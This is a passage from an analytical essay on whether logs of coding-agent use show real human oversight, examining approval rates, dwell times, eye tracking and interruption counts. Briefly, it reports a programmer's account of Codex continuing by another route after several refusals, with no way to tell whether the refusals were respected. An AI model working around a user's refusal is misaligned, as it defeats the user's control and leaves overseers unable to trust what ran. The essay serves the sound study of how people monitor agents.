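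Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). They examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. This rise could have reflected well-earned trust, so the researchers also counted the comments that reviewers attached to particular lines. These fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most (a correlation of −0.556). The researchers concluded that habituation fits the pattern better than trust alone.

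The comment counts don't show whether reviewers were reading less carefully, because reviewers comment mostly when they object to something, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Two other results are stronger evidence that reviewers were checking the agents' work less carefully. Approval of pull requests written by humans fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not simply become lenient. Approval of the agents' work also followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, whereas it should have followed the date if general improvement in the agents were the cause. However, experience and date are hard to separate because they rise together for any one reviewer. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, and they acknowledge that if it improved, the rising approval would be rational.

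### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic takes the 39% rejection rate for plans as a sign that users scrutinise plans more than permission prompts. If people who don't read a plan approve it, users must have read at least 39% of the plans. That minimum is much more useful than the 3% for prompts, and it shows that many users do look at plans. But it doesn't show that they neglect the prompts, because users could read everything in both cases and find that 39% of plans and 3% of commands need changing.

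A difference of that size would not be surprising, because a plan contains many decisions and a user may object to any of them. Suppose each decision independently has a 3% chance of being unacceptable, the same as a single command. A plan with 16 decisions then has a 39% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁶) of containing at least one unacceptable decision.

People also object often when they judge finished work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. The study used a language model to classify the developers' messages and found that users pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7% of turns, often with a correction or a report that something had failed. A developer who approves thirty commands and then complains that the tests still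 fail has a 100% approval rate for those commands but clearly cares about the outcome.

Rejecting a plan is an ordinary step in writing one. In the plan dialog that Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes, the only way to refuse is "No, keep planning", after which the user tells Claude what to change. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes another agent that lets users either approve a plan or have it revised. Users could therefore reject 39% of the versions they see and still eventually approve every plan, after an average of 1/0.61, or 1.64, versions each. A user can also rewrite a plan in a text editor and then approve it, so some approvals follow closer reading than many rejections do.

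Users can switch to plan mode because they want to see a proposal before any work starts, whereas a permission prompt interrupts work under way. Plans are also easier to judge than most permission prompts. Wang and colleagues compared how agent products present requests for approval and found that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while a raw command on a single line, the format of most approval prompts in production, gives them the least.

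Some of these differences support Anthropic's interpretation, since people are likely to read a document more carefully when they asked for it and can understand it. Users probably also give the fortieth shell command of the day less attention than a plan. But the gap between 39% and 3% reflects differences in what users are judging, how well they can judge it and what "no" means, as well as differences in attention, and there is no way to tell how much each contributes to the 36 percentage points.

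### Which prompts reach a person

An approval rate also depends on which actions the product asks about. A user who sees 100 prompts in a week might approve all 90 for routine commands and refuse three of the ten for riskier ones, which gives an approval rate of 97%.

Now the user saves an allow rule that covers 60 of the routine commands. The next week, the work and the user's decisions are the same, but only 40 prompts appear. The user approves 37 of them, so the approval rate falls to 92.5%. If an administrator instead adds a rule that blocks two of the three commands the user would have refused, 98 prompts remain and the user approves 97 of them, or 99%. The user reads just as carefully in all three weeks, but the approval rate falls when a rule removes safe actions from the prompts and rises when a rule removes bad ones.

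Permission modes do this on a larger scale. Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode runs file edits without a prompt, as well as commands that delete, move or copy files inside the working folder. Users who switch to it no longer answer prompts for some of the actions that people say they check most carefully.

Auto mode reduces interruptions much further. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. According to Anthropic, the remaining prompts include those that the user's own rules require and those that appear after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Prompts that follow repeated blocks probably deserve a refusal more often than prompts in Manual mode do. An approval rate of 80% in auto mode could therefore reflect less careful reading than a rate of 97%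 in Manual mode.

The group of people answering prompts also changes. By May 2026, some users had moved to auto mode and others had turned prompts off (see the section on interruptions). If the people most tired of prompts left first, those who remained may have been more careful than average. They could also have been less careful, if the keenest supervisors had moved to auto mode to focus on results.

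Refusals affect later prompts too. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, Codex stopped asking for permission and continued another way. The programmer couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. If it needed no permission, the log would contain no further prompts to reject, even though the user still objected.

Comparing approval rates between products can therefore mislead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex asks for approval when an action needs to cross the boundary of its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely, so Claude Code's Manual mode will produce many prompts that Codex would not show. Even within one system, the rate depends on which actions are counted. OpenAI reports that its automated reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of escalated requests that users had approved, while the effective approval rate across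 all actions, including those that stayed inside the sandbox, was 99.93%.

### Browser warnings

Computer security researchers have dealt with this kind of evidence before. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied 25.4 million security warnings using telemetry from Chrome and Firefox. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users bypassed to continue to the website. They noted that a user who clicks through may have ignored the warning or made an informed decision that it was a false alarm.

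False alarms were so rare for warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites that users should almost never have continued, so *b* in the model was close to 100%. Click-through rates ranged from 7.2% to 23.2%. Akhawe and Felt could conclude from this that the warnings mostly worked, but not that users had read them, because a person may also close an alarming page without reading it.

The browsers also warned users when they could not confirm a site's identity. False alarms were common, often because the site's owner had configured it badly. Users bypassed 70.2% of these warnings in Chrome and 33.0% in Firefox. The browsers differed in which warnings they displayed, so this gap does not show that Chrome's users were more careless. Firefox by default saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who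 turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite its warning. Firefox records one retreat and one click-through, a rate of 50%, while Chrome records one retreat and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%. An allow rule in a coding agent similarly keeps repeat approvals out of the record, which lowers the measured approval rate.

Chrome also did not let users bypass the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, where they would presumably have been most cautious. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

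*Alice in Warningland* found better evidence of attention by breaking down its totals. Chrome users bypassed 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate, which suggests that some people took in what the warning said. When Firefox users opened the dialog for making an exception, they unticked the box for remembering it 21.3% of the time. A person clicking by reflex would probably leave the box ticked. Anthropic could similarly publish separate approval rates for different kinds of command. If users approved file deletions as readily as directory listings, that would strengthen the evidence that they click by reflex, though it would still depend on how many of the deletions were appropriate.

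### Drug alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, for example because of an allergy or a high dose, and doctors override most of these alerts. Researchers have used patients' records to judge whether each override was justified, a check that the Claude Code figures lack.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. In one of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, the override rate did not indicate how many overrides were appropriate. Doctors overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

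A high personal override rate is not a reliable sign of carelessness either. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the 62 clinicians who most often overrode drug interaction alerts in primary care. In a sample of 496 of their overrides, reviewers judged 68.2% appropriate.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) came closest to measuring all the quantities in the model. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, judging both the alert and the doctor's response. Doctors had overridden 355 of the alerts (92.9%), almost exactly the rate at which Claude Code users were approving prompts in March 2026. The reviewers considered 340 of those overrides (96%) justified, because only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant to the patient. But the doctors heeded only 13 of the 28 relevant alerts,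 a catch rate of 46%.

The exact figures are uncertain. Park and colleagues chose types of alert that doctors often overrode. The reviewers' initial agreement was only moderate on the alerts and fair on the responses. The alerts also required no response, so a doctor could pass one without clicking anything.

This hospital's logs were misleading even about what the doctors had done. In an earlier study that relied on logs alone, the team had found an override rate of 61.9%. When they checked patients' records, they found that doctors often withdrew a prescription after an alert and then reordered it within 48 hours. The log had counted these alerts as heeded. Changes in the alert software and in the choice of alerts may also explain part of the difference between the two rates. Agent logs can be misleading in the same way. If a user refuses a command and approves a reworded version a minute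 later, the log counts a rejection even though the action went ahead.

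## What can the time before a click show?

An approval rate is the same whether people click "Yes" half a second after the prompt or two minutes after it. Dwell time captures this difference, but short times are more informative than long ones. Someone who answers faster than a person can read the text has not read all of it since it appeared. With a slow answer, the person may have studied the prompt or may have been doing something else.

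Suppose a prompt appears just after a developer leaves for lunch. The developer returns 40 minutes later, glances at the screen and presses "Yes" within half a second. The log still shows a dwell time of 40 minutes.

The difference also matters when the log is incomplete. For Codex, SyFI TraceLab can only put an upper bound on the wait. If that bound is too short for reading, so was the wait, but the analyst learns very little from a long bound.

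### How fast is too fast?

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute.

Suppose an agent displays a prompt that the user has never seen: "Allow the agent to delete the folder old_reports and all its contents?" The prompt has 12 words, so an average reader, at 238 words per minute, needs 3.0 seconds to read it.

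| Reading speed (words a minute) | What the speed represents | Time for 12 words |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | Slow end of the range for most adults | 4.1 seconds |
| 238 | Average | 3.0 seconds |
| 300 | Fast end of the range for most adults | 2.4 seconds |
| 1,000 | Above this, readers lose much of the meaning | 0.7 seconds |

A user who presses "Yes" after 0.6 seconds would have had to read the prompt at 1,200 words a minute. Reading speed is limited partly by the eyes, which take in text during brief pauses called fixations. Brysbaert quotes a rough estimate that a reader makes four or five fixations a second and sees seven or eight letters clearly in each. In 0.6 seconds, a reader would therefore make three fixations and see 24 letters at most, but the prompt has nearly 60. The user also needs some of the 0.6 seconds to press the key.

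A click after 0.7 to 2.4 seconds is harder to interpret. Most adults could not have read the whole prompt in that time, but they could have scanned it for a dangerous word such as "delete", which is a partial check.

These reading speeds are for ordinary prose. A shell command full of symbols and file paths probably takes longer per word, and people reading in a second language are slower, so a test based on these speeds may count some users as having had time to read a command when they did not.

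Reading-time tests are far too lenient when a short command has complicated effects. At 238 words a minute, `python3 setup.py` takes half a second to read, so someone who clicks after two seconds passes the test without having had time to open the script and check it.

A user can also click very fast and still have checked the command. A developer who has approved `git status` fifty times recognises it at a glance and knows that it only displays information. The agent may also have announced the command in its previous message, so the user could have read it before timing began. The reading-speed test therefore works best on text that is new to the user, and an analyst needs to know how often that user has seen the same command before.

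Users can also mistake a risky command for a familiar one. `git push origin main` sends a developer's changes to a shared project, while `git push --force origin main` can overwrite a colleague's work. A user who notices only that the command is a `git push` could approve either in under a second, so a fast click on the second is a reason for concern even if the user has approved the first many times.

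### Setting a threshold

The simplest way to separate fast responses from slow ones is to set a fixed minimum time, as Google and Meta did with their 750-millisecond rule for code suggestions. But a minimum that suits one message can be wrong for another.

Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. One alert had seven words: "A follow-up provider has not been designated." Another, about a missing dosing weight, had 36. At 238 words a minute, the first takes 1.8 seconds to read and the second takes 9.1. A three-second minimum would flag a doctor who read all of the first alert in two seconds, but not one who spent four seconds on the second and read less than half of it. Setting a separate minimum for each message, by dividing its word count by a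 reading speed, avoids this problem.

Researchers who study exams have had more success with fixed thresholds. In 2005 Wise and Kong introduced response-time effort, the share of questions on which a test-taker spends at least a minimum time. Someone who answers 6 of 40 questions faster than the threshold has a response-time effort of 34/40, or 0.85. Wise and Kong could check whether the threshold made sense because every question had a known correct answer. If the fast answers were guesses, they should have been about as accurate as chance (25% on a question with four options), and they were.

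The same check works badly for permission prompts. If 99% of prompts are acceptable, a user who approves all of them unread is right 99% of the time, and a user who reads and judges every prompt correctly is right 100% of the time. To see the difference, an analyst would need a very large number of ordinary prompts or would have to plant bad actions among them (see the section on planted actions).

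Wise and Gao (2017) also note in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests* that response-time effort is meant only for questions where people choose from a list and must answer before moving on. A permission prompt meets the first condition but only partly meets the second, because the agent has to wait while the user can work in another window. Code completions meet neither condition, because a programmer can ignore a suggestion and keep typing.

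Instead of choosing the threshold in advance, an analyst can estimate it from the response times with a mixture model. The analyst assumes that the times come from two overlapping groups, one fast and one slow. A computer then finds the size, typical time and spread of each group that best fit the data. Let *w* be the share of responses in the fast group, and let *F*(*t*) and *S*(*t*) be the heights of the fast and slow groups' curves at time *t*. The probability that a response at time *t* belongs to the slow group is

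P(slow | *t*) = (1 − *w*)*S*(*t*) / [*wF*(*t*) + (1 − *w*)*S*(*t*)].

Suppose the groups are the same size, with medians of 1 second and 4 seconds, and the logarithms of the times in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. A response after 1 second then has a 2% chance of belonging to the slow group, one after 2 seconds has a 50% chance, and one after 3 seconds has a 90% chance. This makes 2 seconds the natural threshold, but about 8% of the slow group falls below it.

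Now suppose the agent starts asking about routine commands more often, and the fast group grows to 80% of responses. If nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 2.6 seconds. A response after 2.3 seconds, which used to count as slow, now counts as fast. About 19% of the slow group now falls below the threshold.

The model also doesn't show whether the user read each command. The fast group will include familiar commands that the user recognised, and the slow group will include lunch breaks, so labelling the groups "unread" and "read" would misclassify some decisions. A third group for very long waits would help with the lunch breaks. But to find out whether people in the fast group were failing to check, the analyst would need to compare their decisions with a correct answer, as Wise and Kong did.

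### Dwell time in hospitals

McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, introduced the measure to hospital software, where researchers wanted something more informative than the rate at which doctors overrode alerts. They calculated it from three years of logs for 25,965 alerts about drug interactions. The median was 8 seconds, but the longest was 4,913 seconds, or almost 82 minutes, which is far longer than anyone needs to read an alert. Elias and colleagues excluded any time over ten minutes because the doctor might have turned to another task, but a nine-minute phone call would still count as time spent on the alert.

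At Duke, doctors closed 67% of alerts about inpatients in under three seconds. Elias and colleagues accept that doctors may have recognised the alerts and taken in the information that quickly, but they suspect that many went unread. They consider it likely that a large share of the responses under two seconds were habitual. That is plausible, though some could have followed a full reading, since the seven-word alert about a follow-up provider takes 1.4 seconds to read at 300 words a minute.

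Doctors spent longer on alerts about patient safety, a median of 5.2 seconds compared with 2.6 for other alerts. They may have recognised that safety alerts mattered more. But these alerts were also rarer, possibly harder to understand, and more likely to require the doctor to type something or change an order. For inpatients, the median time was 7.1 seconds when the doctor had to type a reply or choose one from a menu, and 2.2 seconds when the doctor only had to accept the alert.

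Refusals in an agent's log could take longer than approvals even if the user read every prompt equally carefully, which is a problem for anyone comparing the two. A user can approve with one key, but may need to move down a menu to refuse, and may also stop to work out what the agent should do instead.

Familiarity lowers dwell time as well. During the Duke study, the hospital introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure that asked doctors to explain how they would respond. The median dwell time was 10 seconds in the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds in the third and stayed there. Doctors may have learned where to look or stopped thinking about the question, and the times fit both explanations.

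*An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) helps to separate them, because the researchers knew the correct response to every alert. They asked 127 university students to enter prescriptions for fictional patients. In the first part, alerts appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of the prescriptions, depending on the student's group. Every student then entered the same 20 prescriptions and saw the same ten alerts, half of which pointed to a real error.

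| Share of prescriptions with alerts in the first part | Median dwell time in the second part | Correct responses in the second part |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 50% | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen many alerts spent about a third less time on each new one than students who had seen few, but they were no less accurate. Time spent on an alert was not significantly associated with responding correctly. The faster students can't simply have been overriding every alert, since that would have been right only half the time.

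Baysari and colleagues suggest that the students learned they didn't need to read the alerts closely. The accuracy figures also fit the simpler explanation that practice made the students more efficient. Either way, the experiment shows that dwell time can fall substantially without a measurable loss of accuracy. It was short and the students were not doctors, so it doesn't show how doctors behave after years of alerts.

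The students failed to cancel an order that contained an error much more often than they failed to override an irrelevant alert. The equivalent mistake with an agent is approving a bad action, which usually does more harm than rejecting a good one. A user can make this mistake after a long wait as well as a short one.

Records of what people did next can make dwell time more informative. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that doctors could open when they chose. Doctors viewed the patient's record immediately after opening 34% of them. They did so for 55% of the alerts that recommended a medication, which called for a decision, and 28% of those that only gave information. When they did not go on to the record, the alert stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds. That is long enough to read about 60 words, but the time alone does not show whether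 the doctor read the alert, decided that no action was needed, or looked away.

### What eye tracking adds

An eye tracker can show whether a person is looking at the code or has left the room. Researchers have used eye trackers to study how programmers inspect AI-written code, but the three studies below did not involve permission prompts.

The oldest study, *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022), tested an early version of GitHub Copilot. Twenty-one computer science students wrote a Minesweeper game in Python, working for 20 minutes with Copilot and 20 minutes with a human partner. With the partner, they spent half the time typing and half watching the partner type. Al Madi had usable eye-tracking data for 15 of the students and measured how long they looked at each token, a small unit of code such as a name or symbol.

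Students looked at each token for an average of 585 milliseconds when working with Copilot, 696 when typing with a partner and 664 when watching the partner. They also made fewer fixations per token with Copilot. Al Madi concluded that programmers pay less visual attention to generated code, and saw some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection.

The comparison is less direct than that conclusion implies. It covers all the code in each period, including any code the students typed themselves while using Copilot. They also tended to produce more code with Copilot, so the same total time looking at code would have meant less time per token. The study did not measure whether the students missed more mistakes.

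The most useful lesson for dwell time is to account for the amount of code. For 50 tokens, the averages add up to 29 seconds of looking with Copilot and 35 when typing with a partner. An analyst who compared only total times could easily miss this difference, or find one where none existed. The 29 seconds also include every look during the session, before and after the student accepted the code, whereas dwell time stops at acceptance.

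Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, did measure whether people found the mistakes. They gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java projects containing faulty code from Copilot, and told a random half where the code had come from. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, and a plugin recorded their actions in the editor, such as switching files, searching for a function or running the program.

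The participants who knew that Copilot had written the code looked at the screen for longer than those who didn't, with total fixations of 254 seconds per task against 207, and fixed more of the bugs, 58% against 45%. This is some support for using time as a sign of scrutiny. But the informed group also appeared to search through the code more and spent less time reading the instructions, so their better results may have come more from what they looked at than from how long they looked.

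The editor records also show that participants checked code away from the text, running the program to examine its output about 7.5 times per task. If a developer approves an agent's edit and then checks it by running the program, the dwell time for the approval doesn't include that check. Mozannar and colleagues found the same problem with code completions.

Tang and colleagues had also told everyone to look for faults. Someone who wants an agent to finish a task may spend just as long on a prompt but be much less suspicious.

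*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) had 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations review four Python files averaging 77 lines each. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of an AI tool. Each section carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code could not explain the result.

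Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. On one section of 25 lines, the label added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. The researchers also measured saccades, the jumps that the eyes make between fixations. Short saccades suggest detailed reading, and long ones suggest skipping parts of the code. The label did not meaningfully change their length. Khojah and colleagues concluded that reviewers had spent more time without reviewing more thoroughly, even though many said they had been more careful.

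That conclusion depends heavily on what saccade length can measure. A reviewer who moves through the code in the same small steps but pauses longer to think about each one could be reviewing it more carefully. The researchers inserted faults into the code but did not score whether participants found them, so we can't tell from the study whether the extra time helped. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review, sometimes looking back and forth between it and the code. They may have spent some of the extra time on that comparison.

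Still, the experiment is a reason to be careful when comparing dwell times. If a company's developers spend 60% longer on agent-written code than on human-written code, they may not be checking it more thoroughly. In this study, a label was enough to produce a difference of that size, and there was no sign of a difference in how people scanned the code.

### The 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

In March 2023, reporters based a public accusation on decision times. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, writing for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, rejected payment claims with the help of a computer system called PXDX. Internal documents showed that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month,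 which would have taken 20 hours at that average speed.

An average reader gets through about five words in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could not have read the patients' files in that time. But the average doesn't show how long they spent on each of the 300,000 decisions. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* (Becker's, 2023) quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," which is 0.2 seconds per claim. If doctors approved the denials in batches of 50, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim would mean a minute per batch rather than 10 seconds. They might have spent that minute glancing down a list, or looking at one claim and ignoring the other 49.

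The reporters also had evidence that did not depend on timing. According to company documents and former officials, the system let doctors reject a claim without opening the patient's file, so even a doctor who spent ten minutes on a claim might not have read the file.

Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. This defence resembles the exception for familiar commands, because a doctor may need very little time to confirm that a code does not match a procedure. But reviewing a patient's medical circumstances is a different task, and the 1.2-second figure is much stronger evidence that doctors skipped that review than that they failed to compare the codes.

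Patients filed a class action in California in July 2023, alleging that Cigna had rejected claims without the individual examination that state law requires. Judge Dale Drozd later ruled partly in Cigna's favour but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint again, as Hilton reported in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The two sides were still gathering evidence from each other when they submitted a joint filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026) on 24 August. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties had agreed to coordinate their questioning of Cigna's witnesses with a second class action over PXDX in Connecticut.

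## Do interruptions show that users are watching the agent?

A user who no longer sees permission prompts can still interrupt the agent while it works. Interrupting takes some initiative because no prompt appears, so it looks like better evidence of attention than a click on "Yes". The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often.

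### What Anthropic measured

The study used data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions and link them to one another, and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. In the API data, Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls, because it has no reliable way to tell which calls belong to the same session.

Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it and group similar cases. Turn lengths come directly from the logs, and the rates of interruption and auto-approval presumably do too. Claude judged why users interrupted, how difficult each task was and how involved the human was, and the researchers checked these judgements against internal data where they could.

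A turn begins when Claude starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The figures for experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

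Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop Claude midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the higher interruption rate indicates "some form of active monitoring" and may also reflect a better sense of when to intervene. Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

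Another result in the same study shows why such counts are hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets this as staff granting Claude more autonomy and needing to step in less. That is reasonable, but by the same logic, a rise in interruptions could mean that the agent is doing worse or that people are asking more of it.

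### Other reasons for the rise

A longer turn gives the user more time to interrupt. Suppose the agent's turns last one minute for new users, who interrupt 5% of them, and two minutes for experienced users, who interrupt 9%. In 100 minutes of agent work, new users would interrupt 5 of 100 turns, and experienced users would interrupt an average of 4.5 of 50. The experienced users' rate per turn is almost double that of the new users, but their rate per minute is a tenth lower.

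If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting in each minute, the chance of an interruption during a two-minute turn is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The share of turns interrupted would rise from 5% to 9%, with no change in the user's behaviour, if turns became about 1.84 times as long.

Anthropic's post doesn't break down turn length by experience, but its later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), suggests that a difference of this size is possible. The study analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, with Claude rating each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt typically set off about five agent actions, and an expert's set off 12. If novices and experts were equally likely to interrupt at any given action, and novices interrupted 5% of turns, experts would interrupt almost 12%.

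Experts bring different work, which explains part of that gap. When Anthropic compared similar tasks, occupations, months and models, each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions, or 41% more from novice to expert. That increase alone would raise the interruption rate from 5% to only about 7%. But the February rates aren't adjusted this way, so the larger, unadjusted gap is the fairer comparison. The main weakness is that expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code. A senior engineer with hundreds of sessions counts as a beginner when asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language.

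Turn length also complicates comparisons between products. Zed's *Agent Metrics* reports median turn times from 37 to 80 seconds for ten agents that people use through the Zed code editor. If every turn lasted its agent's median time, a user with a 5% chance of interrupting in each minute would interrupt 3% of turns with the fastest agent and 7% with the slowest.

Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic acknowledges this in a footnote, and in its own data people interrupt more often when the goal is complex. Similarly, Baumann and colleagues found in their logs from open-source developers that people interrupted more often when they had asked the agent to write code than when they had asked it to explain or test code. The code-writing turns were also nearly twice as long on average, so the effects of difficulty and length are hard to separate.

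The people with the most experience may have been different from the start. Someone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February averaged about five sessions a day. Most new users never work at that pace. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new users are heavy users who interrupt 9% of turns and auto-approve 40% of sessions, and that the other 80 interrupt 4% and auto-approve 15%. If everyone is equally active at first, the group averages are 5% and 20%. After the 80 lighter users drop out, the averages rise to 9% and 40%. Both of Anthropic's trends would then appear without anyone changing their habits.

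Anthropic argues that the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests that users' trust builds steadily. But the same pattern would appear if lighter users gradually dropped out. An analyst would have to follow the same people over time to distinguish the two explanations, and the published curves instead include everyone who was active at each level of experience.

Permission prompts also affect the interruption rate. A new user who dislikes a command can press "No" before it runs, but a user with auto-approve on has to interrupt. Suppose a developer objects to something in 9 of every 100 turns. At first, the developer rejects four of these commands at the permission prompt and interrupts the agent in the other five turns. After turning on auto-approve, the developer has to interrupt in all nine, so the interruption rate rises from 5% to 9% even though the developer is paying no more attention.

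This is close to Anthropic's own account, in which users also replace refusals with interruptions. But if interruptions merely replaced refusals, oversight stayed level despite the rise in interruptions. It could even have fallen. If a new user refused six commands and interrupted five times, that would be eleven interventions, so a later total of nine interruptions and no refusals would be a decline. The study doesn't report refusals by experience, so readers can't add the two together.

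The extra interruptions also may not have happened in auto-approved sessions. Experienced users still ran up to 60% of their sessions without full auto-approve. If they interrupted 15% of turns in those sessions and none in the rest, and turns were spread evenly across sessions, their overall rate would be 9%. This extreme case is unlikely, but it shows that the published figures could arise even if nobody monitored auto-approved sessions. A separate interruption rate for those sessions would resolve the uncertainty.

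### What made people interrupt

An interruption shows that someone was at the keyboard, and the reason for it indicates what that person had noticed. Anthropic had Claude examine 500,000 interruptions, along with the surrounding session, and group them by reason.

| Reason for the interruption | Share | What the user had probably noticed |
|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | A mistake, or a gap in their own instructions |
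| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | The time it was taking, or the amount of work |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Output that was already useful |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or committing the code | 7% | How far the work had got |
| To change the requirements | 5% | Possibly nothing |

Only the largest group, at 32%, clearly includes interruptions prompted by the agent's errors, and it also includes interruptions to add information. In one session that Baumann and colleagues reproduce, a developer asked for a change to a README file, the agent started running installation commands, and the developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word. That developer had evidently seen what the agent was doing and recognised it as wrong. A developer who suddenly remembers that the project uses a different database and stops the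 agent to say so belongs in the same group, but may not have read any of the agent's work.

If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they do so to supply missing context or corrections in about 2.9 of every 100 turns (32% of 9%). They could have noticed far fewer errors than that, or more, because the listed reasons cover only 68% of interruptions and some of the other interruptions may also involve mistakes.

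The 17% of interruptions attributed to slow or excessive work also don't all show that users were checking the agent's work. They could include users who saw from the output that the agent was rewriting files unrelated to the request, but also users who came back after ten minutes and gave up because it was still running, without checking what it had done. Users who had received enough help, or wanted to take over, had presumably looked at some of the output, though they may have found nothing wrong with it.

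If Claude asks for a missing detail, the user doesn't need to interrupt to supply it, so a model that asks more questions could have a lower interruption rate even when people watch it just as closely. Anthropic reports that Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues instead found that users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked questions, in 4.5% of turns compared with about 3%. The two studies may have counted questions differently.

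Some interruptions happen when the agent has already paused. In the data from Baumann and colleagues, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended as the agent presented a finished plan, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Users who stopped the agent there had probably looked at the plan and wanted something different. This is evidence that they read plans, but much weaker evidence that they would have noticed a bad command in the middle of a long run.

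The 4.5% rate is the closest outside check on Anthropic's figures. It is near the rate for Anthropic's new users, and it stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026. That stability doesn't rule out a rise as individual developers gained experience, because newcomers kept joining, and the collection grew from 205 projects in April to 707 in September. The developers also chose to publish their logs, so they may interrupt more or less often than other developers.

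### When nobody interrupts

Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* pointed out in its coverage of the February study. Users may have supervised those turns closely or not at all. The log would contain no interruption whether a user read every command and was satisfied, was in a meeting, or saw a mistake and decided to let the agent finish before correcting it.

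A low interruption rate is poor evidence that users aren't checking the agent's work. In the data from Baumann and colleagues, developers objected after a turn about ten times as often as they interrupted one. Waiting for a turn to end is often sensible when the median turn takes less than a minute and the agent is only editing code.

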